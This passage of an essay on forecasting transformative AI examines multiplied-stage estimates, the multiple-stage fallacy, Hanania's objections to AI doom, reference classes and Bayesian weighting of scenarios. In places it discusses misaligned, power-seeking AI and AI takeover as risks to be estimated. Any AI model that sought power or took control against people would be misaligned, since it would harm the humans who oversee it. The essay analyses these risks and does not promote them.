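| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

With ten steps, a forecaster needs to average about 93% per step to reach even odds. Someone who thinks no one should be more than 80% confident about the future can never get above 11%, whatever the evidence. Modest estimates for the steps thus produce a very confident forecast against the outcome. One author accepted this in the discussion and said that their uncertainty was precisely what made the product small. That is right if the steps are separate hurdles, but if they are not, splitting the problem into ten counts the same doubt several times.

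In an appendix to the essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also count scenarios. They list 20 futures without transformative AI by 2043 and two with it, and suggest 2/22, or 9%, as a possible neutral starting point. They concede that a list with the proportions reversed would have supported 91%. Even so, they say the ten-step calculation embodies the idea that many more paths fail than succeed, combined with humility about each path. Like Alexander's starship list, their list mixes broad and specific entries. It has separate entries for a world war, a pandemic, a chip shortage and an invasion of Taiwan, while one of its two successes is that humans invent and scale up cheap AGI and robots.

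### Steps that can make up for each other

Critics on the forum where the essay appeared mostly accepted the multiplication but disputed the steps. One argued that missing many of the steps would make transformative AI harder to build, but not impossible. Very good algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and very capable AI can work with clumsy robots. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. If the quantities are independent and symmetric about their averages, the sum is above average half the time, but all five are above average only 1 time in 32.

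The same mistake is easy to make with computing costs. Suppose AI needs to become 100,000 times cheaper, and a forecaster expects better algorithms to cut costs 1,000-fold and better chips to cut them 100-fold. If each has a 50% chance of doing at least that well, and the two are independent, the chance that both do is 25%. But a 10,000-fold gain from algorithms and a 10-fold gain from chips would also be enough. If the uncertainty about each (measured in powers of ten) is symmetric, the chance that their combined gain reaches 100,000-fold is 50%.

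Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this mistake where it would matter most. Their 16% estimate for cost combines a range of possible computing needs with a range of possible hardware improvements, and the critic withdrew part of the objection after noticing this. Their 46% estimate for chips and power also averages over high and low needs. The objection applies better to their estimate for robots. One of the two replied that existing robot bodies aren't good enough for most jobs even with a human mind in control, arguing that many people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet almost nobody hires them. This is reasonable evidence about robot bodies in 2023, but it doesn't show how much a more capable AI could do with them, or how quickly it could design better ones.

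Whether robots are a required step depends on the definition. An AI that ran a company and hired people for the physical work would not meet the contest's bar as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read it, but it might well transform the economy. Dropping the robot requirement and the $25 limit raises their total from 0.4% to about 4%, and also dropping the required growth in chips and power raises it to about 9%. These figures are rough because the remaining estimates assumed a world that already had cheap AI and robots. The chances of war and regulation would be different without them.

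### Good surprises and the order of events

The last five steps are all things that could go wrong, and none of the ten is an unexpected event that speeds AI up. One critic proposed adding three: a race between countries like the one to the Moon, an expensive AI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. The full calculation would then be

P(transformative AI) = P(on track) × P(not derailed | on track) + P(not on track) × P(rescued | not on track).

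Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the world a 1.1% chance of being on track and then a 38% chance of avoiding every derailment, for a total of 0.4%. They in effect assign zero probability to a good surprise rescuing a world that is off track. If each of the three good surprises has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the total rises to more than 14%. Even at 1% each, the total is above 3%.

These additions may be too generous. If the first five steps are as hard as the essay claims, most worlds that are off track will miss the deadline by decades, and a boom would have to achieve a great deal to rescue them. The critic acknowledged this, but the total is so small that even unlikely rescues can make up most of it, and anyone who claims less than 1% has to rule them out almost completely. Sanders replied that the essay had not explicitly assigned such scenarios any probability, that doing so was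 very reasonable, and that it led to "much higher numbers".

The order of the steps caused more confusion. If the first five steps have happened by 2043, the world already has transformative AI by the essay's definition, and a later war would not change that. Sanders explained that the derailments would happen earlier and so change the estimates listed above them. The essay first estimates how likely transformative AI is to arrive if nothing derails it, and then how likely something is to derail a world otherwise on track.

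That version is coherent, but it is hard to apply consistently. One critic pointed out that if chip production has grown massively, Taiwan probably no longer makes nearly all the advanced AI chips, so a Chinese invasion should matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might depend too much on where factories were in 2023. Another critic doubted that the risk of a depression would stay at its historical level of roughly one every 200 years while AI was on the verge of doing nearly all human work. The estimate was also based on half of such depressions pushing AI past the deadline, and this critic thought one in ten was more realistic.

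A similar problem affects the step on learning. If AGI arrived in 2028, it would have 15 years to learn human jobs before the 2043 deadline, but if it arrived in 2038, it would have about five. The step "People invent the algorithms by 2043" covers both cases, so the 40% estimate for learning has to average over them. One author agreed that this estimate depended heavily on the date. A model that gave each milestone a range of dates would handle this better than a list of yes-or-no steps.

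Sanders has not given a new overall probability that reflects these concessions. After the contest, he noted with some disappointment that about five of the six winning essays were about the risks of AI rather than whether it would arrive by 2043. One winning essay estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages, and Sanders agreed with a critic that the essay's greater error was treating those stages as independent.

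### The first three steps in late 2026

The steps on algorithms, learning and cost have a joint probability of under 4% in the essay, which accounts for most of the low total. The evidence on all three has changed since 2023.

The case for doubting the algorithms looks weaker. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that people had been expecting AGI later until the mood suddenly reversed. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Since then AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. With 16 years left until 2043, 60% now looks low for intellectual work.

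It is harder to say the same for physical work. Karpathy, who used to lead autonomous driving at Tesla, also said in October 2025 that self-driving cars were nowhere near finished. In 2023 one of the essay's authors said that self-driving taxis all over the United States by 2030, but few in other countries, would fit the forecast. Cars that could quickly learn the signs and rules of any new country would change the author's mind, as strong evidence that AGI was closer.

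The essay predicted that AI might improve itself quickly at things that are easy to simulate and more slowly where it has to learn from the real world, and progress in learning has been uneven in much this way. Mathematics and coding suit fast self-improvement because a computer can check many of the answers, while swimming lessons, an example used by one of its authors, require learning from the real world. The 40% may therefore still be reasonable for nearly all jobs, but it is less relevant to a definition that AI could meet by automating research.

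The cost estimate has held up worst. Critics pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 already wrote text for far less than $25 an hour, and that AI could match people at many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation the essay attributes to the brain. These systems could not do every human job, so they do not refute an estimate for AI that can, but each skill that AI can perform cheaply makes the brain a less convincing guide to the cost of the rest. Wiblin adds that inference scaling (letting a model compute for longer to get better answers) turned out to matter less than people had believed. This is encouraging for costs, because users pay for the longer computation every time they run the model.

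Changing one step still leaves the total low, however. One author said that lowering the brain estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the cost step. Raising that step from 16% to 36% would bring the total to only 0.9%. Someone who now gave the first three steps 90%, 70% and 50% would get about 3%. Even if all three were certain, the other seven would limit the total to about 10%.

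Another dispute is whether AI would speed up the remaining steps. The essay casts doubt on this by noting that steam engines, electricity and computers all helped people make more of the same technology without causing a sudden explosion of growth. It also argues that a lack of money limits research more than a lack of clever people does, since there are already millions of clever people whom nobody pays to work on AI. In the discussion, one of the authors said the rate at which AI improves itself was probably the biggest disagreement with their main critic. If AI does most of the work of designing robots and chip factories, the 60% and 46% are too low. An early arrival would also leave less time for wars and pandemics, and the essay says readers who expect AI within ten years should substantially lower the estimates for those risks.

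### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver divided the contest into six stages, from the early "free-for-all" to the party convention, and gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had survived the first four stages. With a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, he would have had a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

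Yudkowsky used this case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into stages, gives each a probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. He identifies three errors:

- People multiply unconditional probabilities. Even those who know better find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages went well.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so some of the stages are not really necessary.
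- They tend to choose middling probabilities, so adding stages can push the total as low as they like. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more.

Someone can make the first error without being careless about politics. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a much stronger candidate than he looked, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and a weak one has a 45% chance. Before the race, Trump's chance of surviving any given stage is about 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of surviving all six is 6%, about four times the result of multiplying the chances for the separate stages. After four successes he is probably the strong candidate, and his chance of surviving the last two stages is 59%.

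Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was too low, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The comparison with the markets is better evidence because it directly tests the estimate for the last two stages. Correcting only those two stages would have raised the original forecast from 1.6% to about 5%, so most of the surprise came from the first four stages.

Yudkowsky concludes that people should avoid the method altogether. He also cites a calculation by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, as a ridiculous example. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his estimates were conditional from the start and he saw only one main route from being frozen to being revived. He had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had been high enough. He admitted that the "other" categories in an early version added up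 to a 75% chance of failure, which he later reduced.

Kaufman thinks the method is usually a good one. Businesses use it to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and he says it works much better there than guessing the final figure. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters used it all the time. These are stronger precedents than a single bad forecast about Trump. But nobody can measure how often civilisations with the right algorithms go on to build enough robots, the way a business can measure how many people move from one page to the next.

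A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why even careful conditioning can fall short. By Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen properly and staying frozen. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and well funded. The same reason would make somebody more likely to develop a way to revive people. A forecaster who works down a long list of steps can easily miss such a reason, because it does not belong to any one step.

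Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, coined the name "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that the chain rule of probability is false. He agrees that Yudkowsky noticed a real problem, but says the actual mistakes are treating optional stages as required and failing to condition each stage's probability properly on the earlier ones. He adds that how the earlier stages went well also matters. If an AI company fixes three problems only after each has occurred, that is a reason to doubt it will prevent the fourth, but if it prevented all three, there is more reason for hope. Byrnes was discussing AI safety, but the same applies to whether transformative AI will arrive. If one technical problem was hard to solve, that may suggest the next will be hard too, while an easy solution suggests that the whole field is easier than people thought.

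Someone who applies the name to the 0.4% estimate therefore still has to say which step is unnecessary or which conditional estimate is wrong, as the best forum critics did.

### A list of obstacles is the same calculation

Hanania starts from the opposite end. He argues about AI doom, meaning that misaligned AI kills everyone, and says sceptics need only one of their objections to be right. If there are ten independent objections, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is

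1 − 0.8^10 = 89%.

This is the chain rule again. Doom happens only if every obstacle fails to prevent it. Ten obstacles that each have a 20% chance of preventing doom are therefore equivalent to ten required steps that each have an 80% chance of happening. The probability that all ten obstacles fail is 11%, as in the earlier table.

Hanania then lists eight objections, with probabilities he says he made up.

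| Objection | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% |
| Aligning AI with human values turns out to be fairly easy | 30% |
| AI will seek power only if someone programs it to | 25% |
| AI will simply be benevolent | 10% |
| AI will find it useful to negotiate with people | 10% |
| Powerful AIs will keep one another in check | 10% |
| AI research will stagnate indefinitely | 35% |
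| People misunderstand what intelligence is | 35% |

If all eight are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 88%, which leaves a 12% chance of doom. Hanania then allows a 40% chance that nobody could prevent the disaster even in theory, and a 40% chance that politics would stop them if they could. Multiplying 12% by 60% twice gives about a 4% chance that AI is a mortal danger that people can prevent.

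The 88% relies heavily on independence. Without it, all that follows from the eight numbers is that

the largest probability ≤ P(at least one is true) ≤ the sum of the probabilities,

with an upper limit of 100%. If the objections overlap as much as possible, so that the less likely ones are true only when the likeliest are, the answer is 35%. If they overlap as little as possible, it is 100%, because the eight probabilities add up to 180%. A reader could accept every one of Hanania's estimates and still put the chance of doom as high as 65%, provided that the objections, when true, really do rule it out.

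Hanania concedes that "you can divide the arguments however you want" and that some of his overlap. He suspects that the objection about power-seeking is part of the one about easy alignment, and that the objections about diminishing returns and the nature of intelligence are similar. Treating each pair as one objection, with the higher of its two probabilities, leaves six objections and lowers the chance that at least one is true from 88% to 78%.

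He thinks further division would mostly help the sceptics, since he could list all the ways of solving alignment separately. But a finer list should not change the total unless it brings new information. Suppose someone splits the 30% for easy alignment into three independent methods. For the total to stay at 30%, each method should get about 11%. If each gets 20% because that feels modest, the total rises to 49% solely because of the splitting. The experiments on unpacking suggest that people often make this mistake.

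Most of these objections don't affect whether transformative AI arrives. A benevolent AI could transform the world, and so could several AIs that kept one another in check. Only stagnation would clearly prevent transformative AI. The objections about diminishing returns and the nature of intelligence might also rule it out if strong forms of them are true. Counting all three as complete obstacles gives a 68% chance of no transformative AI if they are independent, and 35% to 95% otherwise, depending on how they are related. Counting only stagnation gives a 35% chance.

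### The same method with routes

One reader answered Hanania by reversing the calculation, arguing that there are also many ways AI could kill everyone and only one has to work. The same reversal applies to transformative AI. If ten independent routes could lead to it, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 89%.

A sceptic with ten obstacles and an enthusiast with ten routes can therefore each claim 89%, though both cannot be right about the same event. The sceptic's figure assumes that transformative AI arrives unless something on the list stops it, and the enthusiast's assumes that it doesn't arrive unless a route on the list succeeds. (Which side should have to prove its case is a separate dispute.)

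To combine the two lists, a forecaster has to say what the 20% for each route means. If it is the chance of success when no obstacle occurs, and any obstacle blocks every route, the probability of transformative AI is 11% times 89%, or about 10%. If the 20% already allows for the obstacles, multiplying by 11% counts them twice. The obstacles may also block only some routes. A shortage of advanced chips could stop larger language models but matter much less to a new method that needs little computation.

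### Common causes

Obstacles often share a cause. If AI research turned out to be much harder than people expect, models would stop improving, investors would lose interest, companies would cancel chip factories, and researchers would move to other fields. A list might count these as four obstacles, but they would tend to occur together.

Correlation between obstacles can greatly raise the chance of getting past all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is much harder than people think. If it is, each of ten obstacles has an 80% chance of stopping transformative AI, and if it isn't, each has a 5% chance. Within each case the obstacles are independent. Each obstacle still has an overall probability of 20%, as in Hanania's example, but the chance of getting past all ten is 48%, compared with 11% if the obstacles were fully independent.

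The chain rule gives the same 48% if the forecaster conditions each step on the success of the earlier ones. The first step has an 80% chance of success. If it succeeds, AI is probably not in the hard case, so the chance for the second step rises to 91%, and the chances for later steps approach 95%. A forecaster who used 80% for every step because 95% seemed overconfident would get 11%.

Routes also tend to succeed or fail together, since many of them depend on the same chips or learning methods. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a breakthrough that helps all of them, and each of ten routes has an 80% chance of success with it and a 5% chance without it. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 52%, whereas treating the routes as independent, each with its overall 20% chance, would give 89%. An enthusiast's long list of routes is therefore open to the same criticism as a sceptic's long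 list of obstacles.

Some obstacles make each other less likely. Governments have little reason to ban AI that has stopped improving, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect regulation mainly in worlds where AI is advancing quickly. Suppose a technical stall and a ban each have a 35% chance of preventing transformative AI. If they are independent, the chance that at least one prevents it is 58%. If a stall removes any reason for a ban, so that the two never occur together, the chance is 70%. If a ban would come only in worlds where research had already stalled, the chance is still 35%.

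## Which outcome counts as the default

Sceptics who count futures or multiply steps have to make estimates. They can avoid most of this work by claiming that a future without transformative AI is the default and needs no argument. They reason that the world usually carries on much as before, so people who predict a break with the past have to prove their case, and any weakness in that case makes the ordinary future more likely. This argument is harder to answer than a count of scenarios because it relies on history, not on how somebody drew up a list.

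The idea of a burden of proof comes from the courts. If prosecutors fail to prove their case, the defendant goes free, even if the judge still thinks the defendant probably did it. The rule settles what the court does, but a forecaster needs a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks some argument for transformative AI has a chance t of being sound. If it is sound, the forecaster would put transformative AI at p, and if it isn't, the forecaster falls back on a starting probability q. Then

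P(transformative AI) = t × p + (1 − t) × q.

Let p be 80%. If the forecaster gives the argument a weight of 50%, a starting probability q of 1% leads to a forecast of about 41%, and a q of 20% leads to 50%. If the weight is only 10%, the forecasts fall to about 9% and 26%. Doubting the argument moves the forecast towards q, which supports very low odds only if q is very low, so the sceptic still has to explain where q comes from.

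### A high burden for believers

Fisher and Severini make the most explicit case that the burden of proof lies with believers, whom they call "transformationalists". They argue that anyone who thinks AGI is near must defend the three assumptions described earlier, about non-biological intelligence, the constancy of history and exponential technological growth. Those who think the transformation is inevitable must also be certain of all three. They consider this stronger position closer to faith in technology than to science. They allow that a weaker, probabilistic version could succeed, but they assign no probabilities and count no scenarios. They conclude that the burden is high, which leaves open how likely transformative AI is.

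Two of the three assumptions are less one-sided than they look. A sceptic who expects growth to continue at its usual pace also assumes that history will keep working as it has. And transformative AI doesn't require endless exponential growth. Progress could follow an S-curve, rising fast and then levelling off. If it levelled off late enough, it could still change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

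Fisher and Severini criticise some sceptics for trusting S-curves too much. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected use to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini say that about 92% of Americans now use the internet and that the share is still rising.

Fisher and Severini's three regimes (stagnation, steady state and singularity) make it hard to treat any one of them as the default. In a steady state, innovations keep pace with the bottlenecks that hold them back. Fisher and Severini cite evidence suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort must double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year, to keep progress steady. That growth requires more researchers, or machines that can do their work. The same evidence is a real argument for stagnation, but a sceptic who uses it is relying on figures that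 others can check instead of assuming that stagnation is the default.

### Karnofsky's starting probabilities

Many people find forecasts of transformative AI this century too wild to accept without very good evidence. Karnofsky reacted this way at first and tried to work out what could justify the reaction. He thinks it usually rests on some simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a founder may have good reasons to think her startup will be the next Google, but out of perhaps millions of startups, hardly any have had that kind of success. That record gives her claim a low starting probability, which her evidence has to overcome.

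The lowest starting probability he considers comes from counting centuries. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past and every century has an equal chance of being the most important, the chance for this one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. (Karnofsky was defending a 15 to 30% chance that it is, which is a stronger claim than the arrival of transformative AI.)

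He answers that this century is visibly unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and programmable computers are less than a century old. He raises the starting probability to about 1 in 1,000 to account for humanity's recent progress. He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own figures, so he accepts that he has a burden of proof to meet.

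The "semi-informative priors" report gives a much higher starting point by looking only at attempts to build AGI. Its method extends an old puzzle about someone who knows nothing of astronomy except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, and who wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. For AGI, the repeated event is another year of failure. In one simple version of the rule, if the chance of success in the first year was 1/a, then after N years of failure the chance of success within the next m years is

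m / (a + N + m − 1).

People often date AI research from 1956, which makes 70 years of failure by the end of 2026. If a is 2, the chance of success by the end of 2040 is 14/85, or 16%. But this assumes that researchers had an even chance of building AGI in their first year, which is absurd. If a is 300, the chance falls to 4%. It rises back to 16% if one counts research effort instead of years and the next 14 years contain as much effort as the past 70.

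The report gives ranges of 1 to 18% by 2036, 3 to 25% by 2060 and 5 to 35% by 2100. Its best guess for 2060 is 13%. These figures are lower than Karnofsky's, but ordinary evidence about progress in AI could close the gap.

A sceptic can also point out that the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for over 200 years, while the kind of AI Karnofsky has in mind might raise that to 100% a year or more. Karnofsky finds this objection reasonable, and it makes him particularly doubtful that such AI will arrive before 2036. But he replies that 200 years is a short stretch of history. Over thousands of years growth has mostly sped up, and one projection of that trend reaches explosive growth (more than 30% a year) between 2043 and 2065. The projection is shaky, because the model, as its author warned, cannot fully accommodate a change as sudden as the industrial revolution, and because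 historians of growth disagree about whether the record shows steady acceleration or several separate eras.

According to the review of old forecasts that Karnofsky summarises, hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and afterwards few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect. Later booms mostly concerned narrower products. There was therefore one long period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, although many sceptics also say that enthusiasts have always thought it was just around the corner. Karnofsky notes that his organisation, Open Philanthropy, produced this review and the reports on research effort and growth, so they are not independent of one another.

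His broadest objection is that some versions of the "too wild" reaction would lead people in any century to deny that theirs is the most important. Some people will presumably live in that century, and he argues that we should distrust any rule that reliably gives them the wrong answer. This objection is weaker than it seems. If one century in 1,000 is exceptional, always answering "not this one" is right 999 times out of 1,000. The rule is poor mainly because it leaves out what people can observe about their own century.

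### Extraordinary growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues for a heavy burden of proof on a narrower claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one model of this process, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months the AI is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and the curve shoots up without limit as the 18-month mark gets closer. Thorstad holds that such claims are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence. In his view, it isn't enough to show that the growth is physically possible or to offer a few suggestive considerations.

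Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. A well-known model from 1960 implied that world population would become infinite in 2026 if growth continued on the same pattern, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Good ideas also get harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. And a process can only go as fast as its slowest parts allow. If engineers speed up nine tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole algorithm gets only ten times faster.

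In a footnote, Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability. On that definition his rule follows from the arithmetic of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × strength of the evidence,

where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim that starts at 1% needs evidence with a strength of 99 to reach even odds, while a claim that starts at 20% needs a strength of only 4. Nearly everyone can accept the rule, and the dispute is over which claims start low.

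Bostrom's growth curve deserves a low starting probability, because very few quantities have grown a thousandfold in 18 months. But Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he leaves aside weaker claims about AI's economic effects, which he says deserve serious consideration. AI that matched human scientists and ran in millions of copies could be transformative even if its intelligence stopped growing. A sceptic who cites Thorstad against transformative AI therefore needs a separate reason to give it a low starting probability.

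### Rival reference classes

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar past cases. It depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar, so it is a less neutral starting point than it seems. Scott Alexander's reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten gives two base rates for human extinction from AI that differ only because they use different reference classes. People have made about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, and none of them killed everyone, so the rate is about 0%. But about a dozen times, by his count, a more intelligent species has descended from an earlier human-like one and wiped it out every time, so the rate is about 100%.

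Neither class fits AI well, because no earlier invention could make its own plans, and the successor species evolved over many generations without designers who could test them or switch them off. Alexander also simplifies what happened to the predecessors. He calls the exchange "reference class tennis", a term from the forum LessWrong, where people advise against arguing this way.

If someone divides their confidence between the two classes, their estimate still depends heavily on how they divide it. Under the sunrise rule, no extinctions in 100 inventions gives a 1% risk for the next one, and 12 displacements in 12 cases gives a 93% risk. Someone who is 90% sure that AI belongs with the inventions would still get a risk of about 10%, nearly all of it from the class they consider unlikely. To get a risk near zero, a sceptic has to be almost certain that AI belongs with the inventions.

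In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of reference classes for AI catastrophe, Freitas-Groff (2023) concedes that superhuman AGI is "in a real sense unprecedented". Transformative AI is similarly unprecedented. The table gives starting probabilities that it will arrive by 2100, before accounting for recent progress.

| Reference class | Record | Starting probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
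| Changes as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Two in roughly 10,000 years | 1.5% |
| Attempts to build AGI | No success between 1956 and 2021 | 20%, with a range of 5 to 35% |
| Years of steady economic growth | About 200 without a break | 27% |
| The whole history of economic growth | Growth has mostly accelerated | High, since the projection reaches explosive growth by 2065 |

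The second row comes from the report Karnofsky summarises. The first assumes a constant rate, and the third uses the sunrise rule with a set to 2, which is generous to believers. The last two rows also cover growth from any cause, so a forecaster would have to ask whether AI would cause it. Even so, the sceptic's own record of 200 steady years doesn't produce a tiny number, because 74 more years is a long time compared with 200. The low figure in the first row requires treating the present as a typical moment in the last 10,000 years.

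People who expect transformative AI can also misuse reference classes, by dismissing every precedent on the grounds that AI will be different. Since no one has yet seen the AI in question, no past case can ever count against that claim. To set a base rate aside fairly, a forecaster has to name a difference that matters and point to evidence of it. One such difference is that AI, unlike electricity, can help do research on itself, and people can measure how much it contributes.

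### AI as normal technology

The most influential recent case for continuity with the past is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", and they expect AI to have large economic and social effects over decades. It will take that long, they argue, because after an AI method is invented, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work.

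Electricity followed this pattern. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Productivity rose once factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely let them learn from mistakes on public roads.

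The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, argues in its reply *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most eager users determine how quickly a technology matters, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to adopt official tools for predicting sepsis, yet one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their institutions. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show how widely people have tried AI but not how much of the work it does, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's point about working hours.

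The reply is stronger when applied to AI companies. They face little regulation, know how to use AI and can put a new model to work at once, so slow adoption by hospitals would not stop AI from speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project also doubts that the long development of self-driving cars reveals a fixed limit, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months and an AI that learned as efficiently from experience would not need two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the main obstacles lie outside the AI, in institutions, laws and the need to experiment in the real world, and that an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

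This essay doesn't justify treating non-transformative AI as the default. Narayanan and Kapoor give a causal account of why effects will be slow, but it could be wrong, and they say in the newsletter that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. They describe what they consider the median outcome without trying to attach probabilities, and a median leaves about half the probability for faster change. Slow change can also be transformative. The industrial revolution took generations, so AI that remade the economy over 50 years could meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and still behave as they predict. They object to being called AI sceptics, and say that their expectations for jobs are more aggressive than those of many economists who study the subject.

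Another critique, the LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A slow start is compatible with several reference classes, so it does little to show which one is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject base rates for catastrophe, writing that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk. This can be consistent with their use of electricity as a precedent, since people may reorganise factories at a similar pace whatever the new machine is. But it means they cannot use history to give disaster a low starting probability, and the AI Futures Project accuses them of treating an uncertain risk as if it were absent.

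The group compares this with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020 Cowen described a dispute between "growthers", who extrapolated the rising number of cases, and "base-raters", who trusted that most of the world does not change quickly most of the time. He didn't know who was right but was becoming more worried. The base-raters' rule usually works, but it failed when a process that people could already measure was growing fast. The AI Futures Project admits that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. One failure doesn't show how often base rates mislead, but it is a reason to check whether a measurable process is growing fast before relying on them.

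### What a future without transformative AI contains

People can also adopt a default without noticing when they argue against a single scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024), complains about critics who assume that very capable AI will turn out well, pick one bad scenario, and reject one of its steps. Sometimes they say only that the scenario has many steps and one of them will surely fail. They conclude that things will go well, though they have ruled out only that scenario. His complaint is about catastrophe, but someone who finds a flaw in AI 2027 and concludes that nothing transformative will happen makes the same mistake.

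Mowshowitz also lists more than 30 arguments against transformative AI. He considers most of them poor, but takes seriously the possibility that AI is near the top of an S-curve and will soon become much more expensive to improve. The length of the list shows that "nothing transformative" is an outcome class. Its members include a technical plateau, slow adoption and a political halt, each of which makes different claims about the world:

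- A technical plateau has to begin before AI can do most research, and nobody can find a way past it before the deadline. Falling research productivity is not enough by itself. Thorstad reports that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving on schedule because companies spent far more on the research. A plateau needs the spending to stop keeping up.
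- Slow adoption has to slow the uses that matter most. If hospitals and law firms hold back while AI companies automate their own research, the delay may be short.
- A political halt needs rival governments to agree, or one government to control enough of the chips, and the halt has to last. Mowshowitz once found it plausible that people would simply decide not to build such AI, but by 2024 he considered that a dim hope.

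Calling the ordinary course of events the default is also reasonable for next year but much less so for the end of the century. If it has a 2% chance of ending in any given year, it has about a 75% chance of lasting through 2040 but only a 22% chance of lasting through 2100.

A sceptic can rightly reply that people can expect a failure without knowing its cause. Someone who knows that nine out of ten drugs fail in trials can bet against a new drug without saying whether it will prove useless, toxic or too expensive. Likewise, a sceptic about transformative AI need not show that a plateau, slow adoption or a ban is likely by itself. But the bet against the drug is sound because thousands of similar drugs have gone through similar trials. Transformative AI has no such record, and the reference classes people use instead give starting probabilities from 1.5% upwards.

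## Weighting scenarios by evidence

A forecaster who stops counting scenarios still has to decide how much weight each one deserves. Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change those weights. If the list is a partition, the probability of a scenario s after some evidence E is

P(s | E) = P(s) × P(E | s) / the sum of P(t) × P(E | t) over every scenario t on the list.

P(s) is the scenario's weight before the evidence. P(E | s), called the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the scenario were true. Dividing by the sum makes the new weights add up to 1.

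In an illustrative example, a forecaster lists ten scenarios for the period up to 2040 and gives each a starting weight of 10%. In four, AI progress reaches a plateau. In three, AI keeps improving, but slow adoption or a political halt prevents a transformation. The other three are transformative. The forecaster then learns that AI is speeding up AI research.

| Kind of scenario | Number | Weight before | Likelihood of the evidence | Weight × likelihood | Weight after |
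|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 4 | 40% | 0.1 | 0.04 | 9% |
| Slow adoption or political halt | 3 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 35% |
| Transformative | 3 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 56% |

The last products add up to 0.43, and 0.24 divided by 0.43 is 56%. The probability of transformative AI has risen from 30% to 56%, although it still accounts for only three of the ten scenarios.

The starting weights still depend on how the list is drawn up. If a sceptic splits the four plateaus into eight and weights all 14 scenarios equally, the probability of transformative AI starts at 21% and ends at 51%. The split changes that probability by almost nine percentage points before the evidence is applied and by less than five afterwards. It would have no effect if the eight plateaus shared the original 40%.

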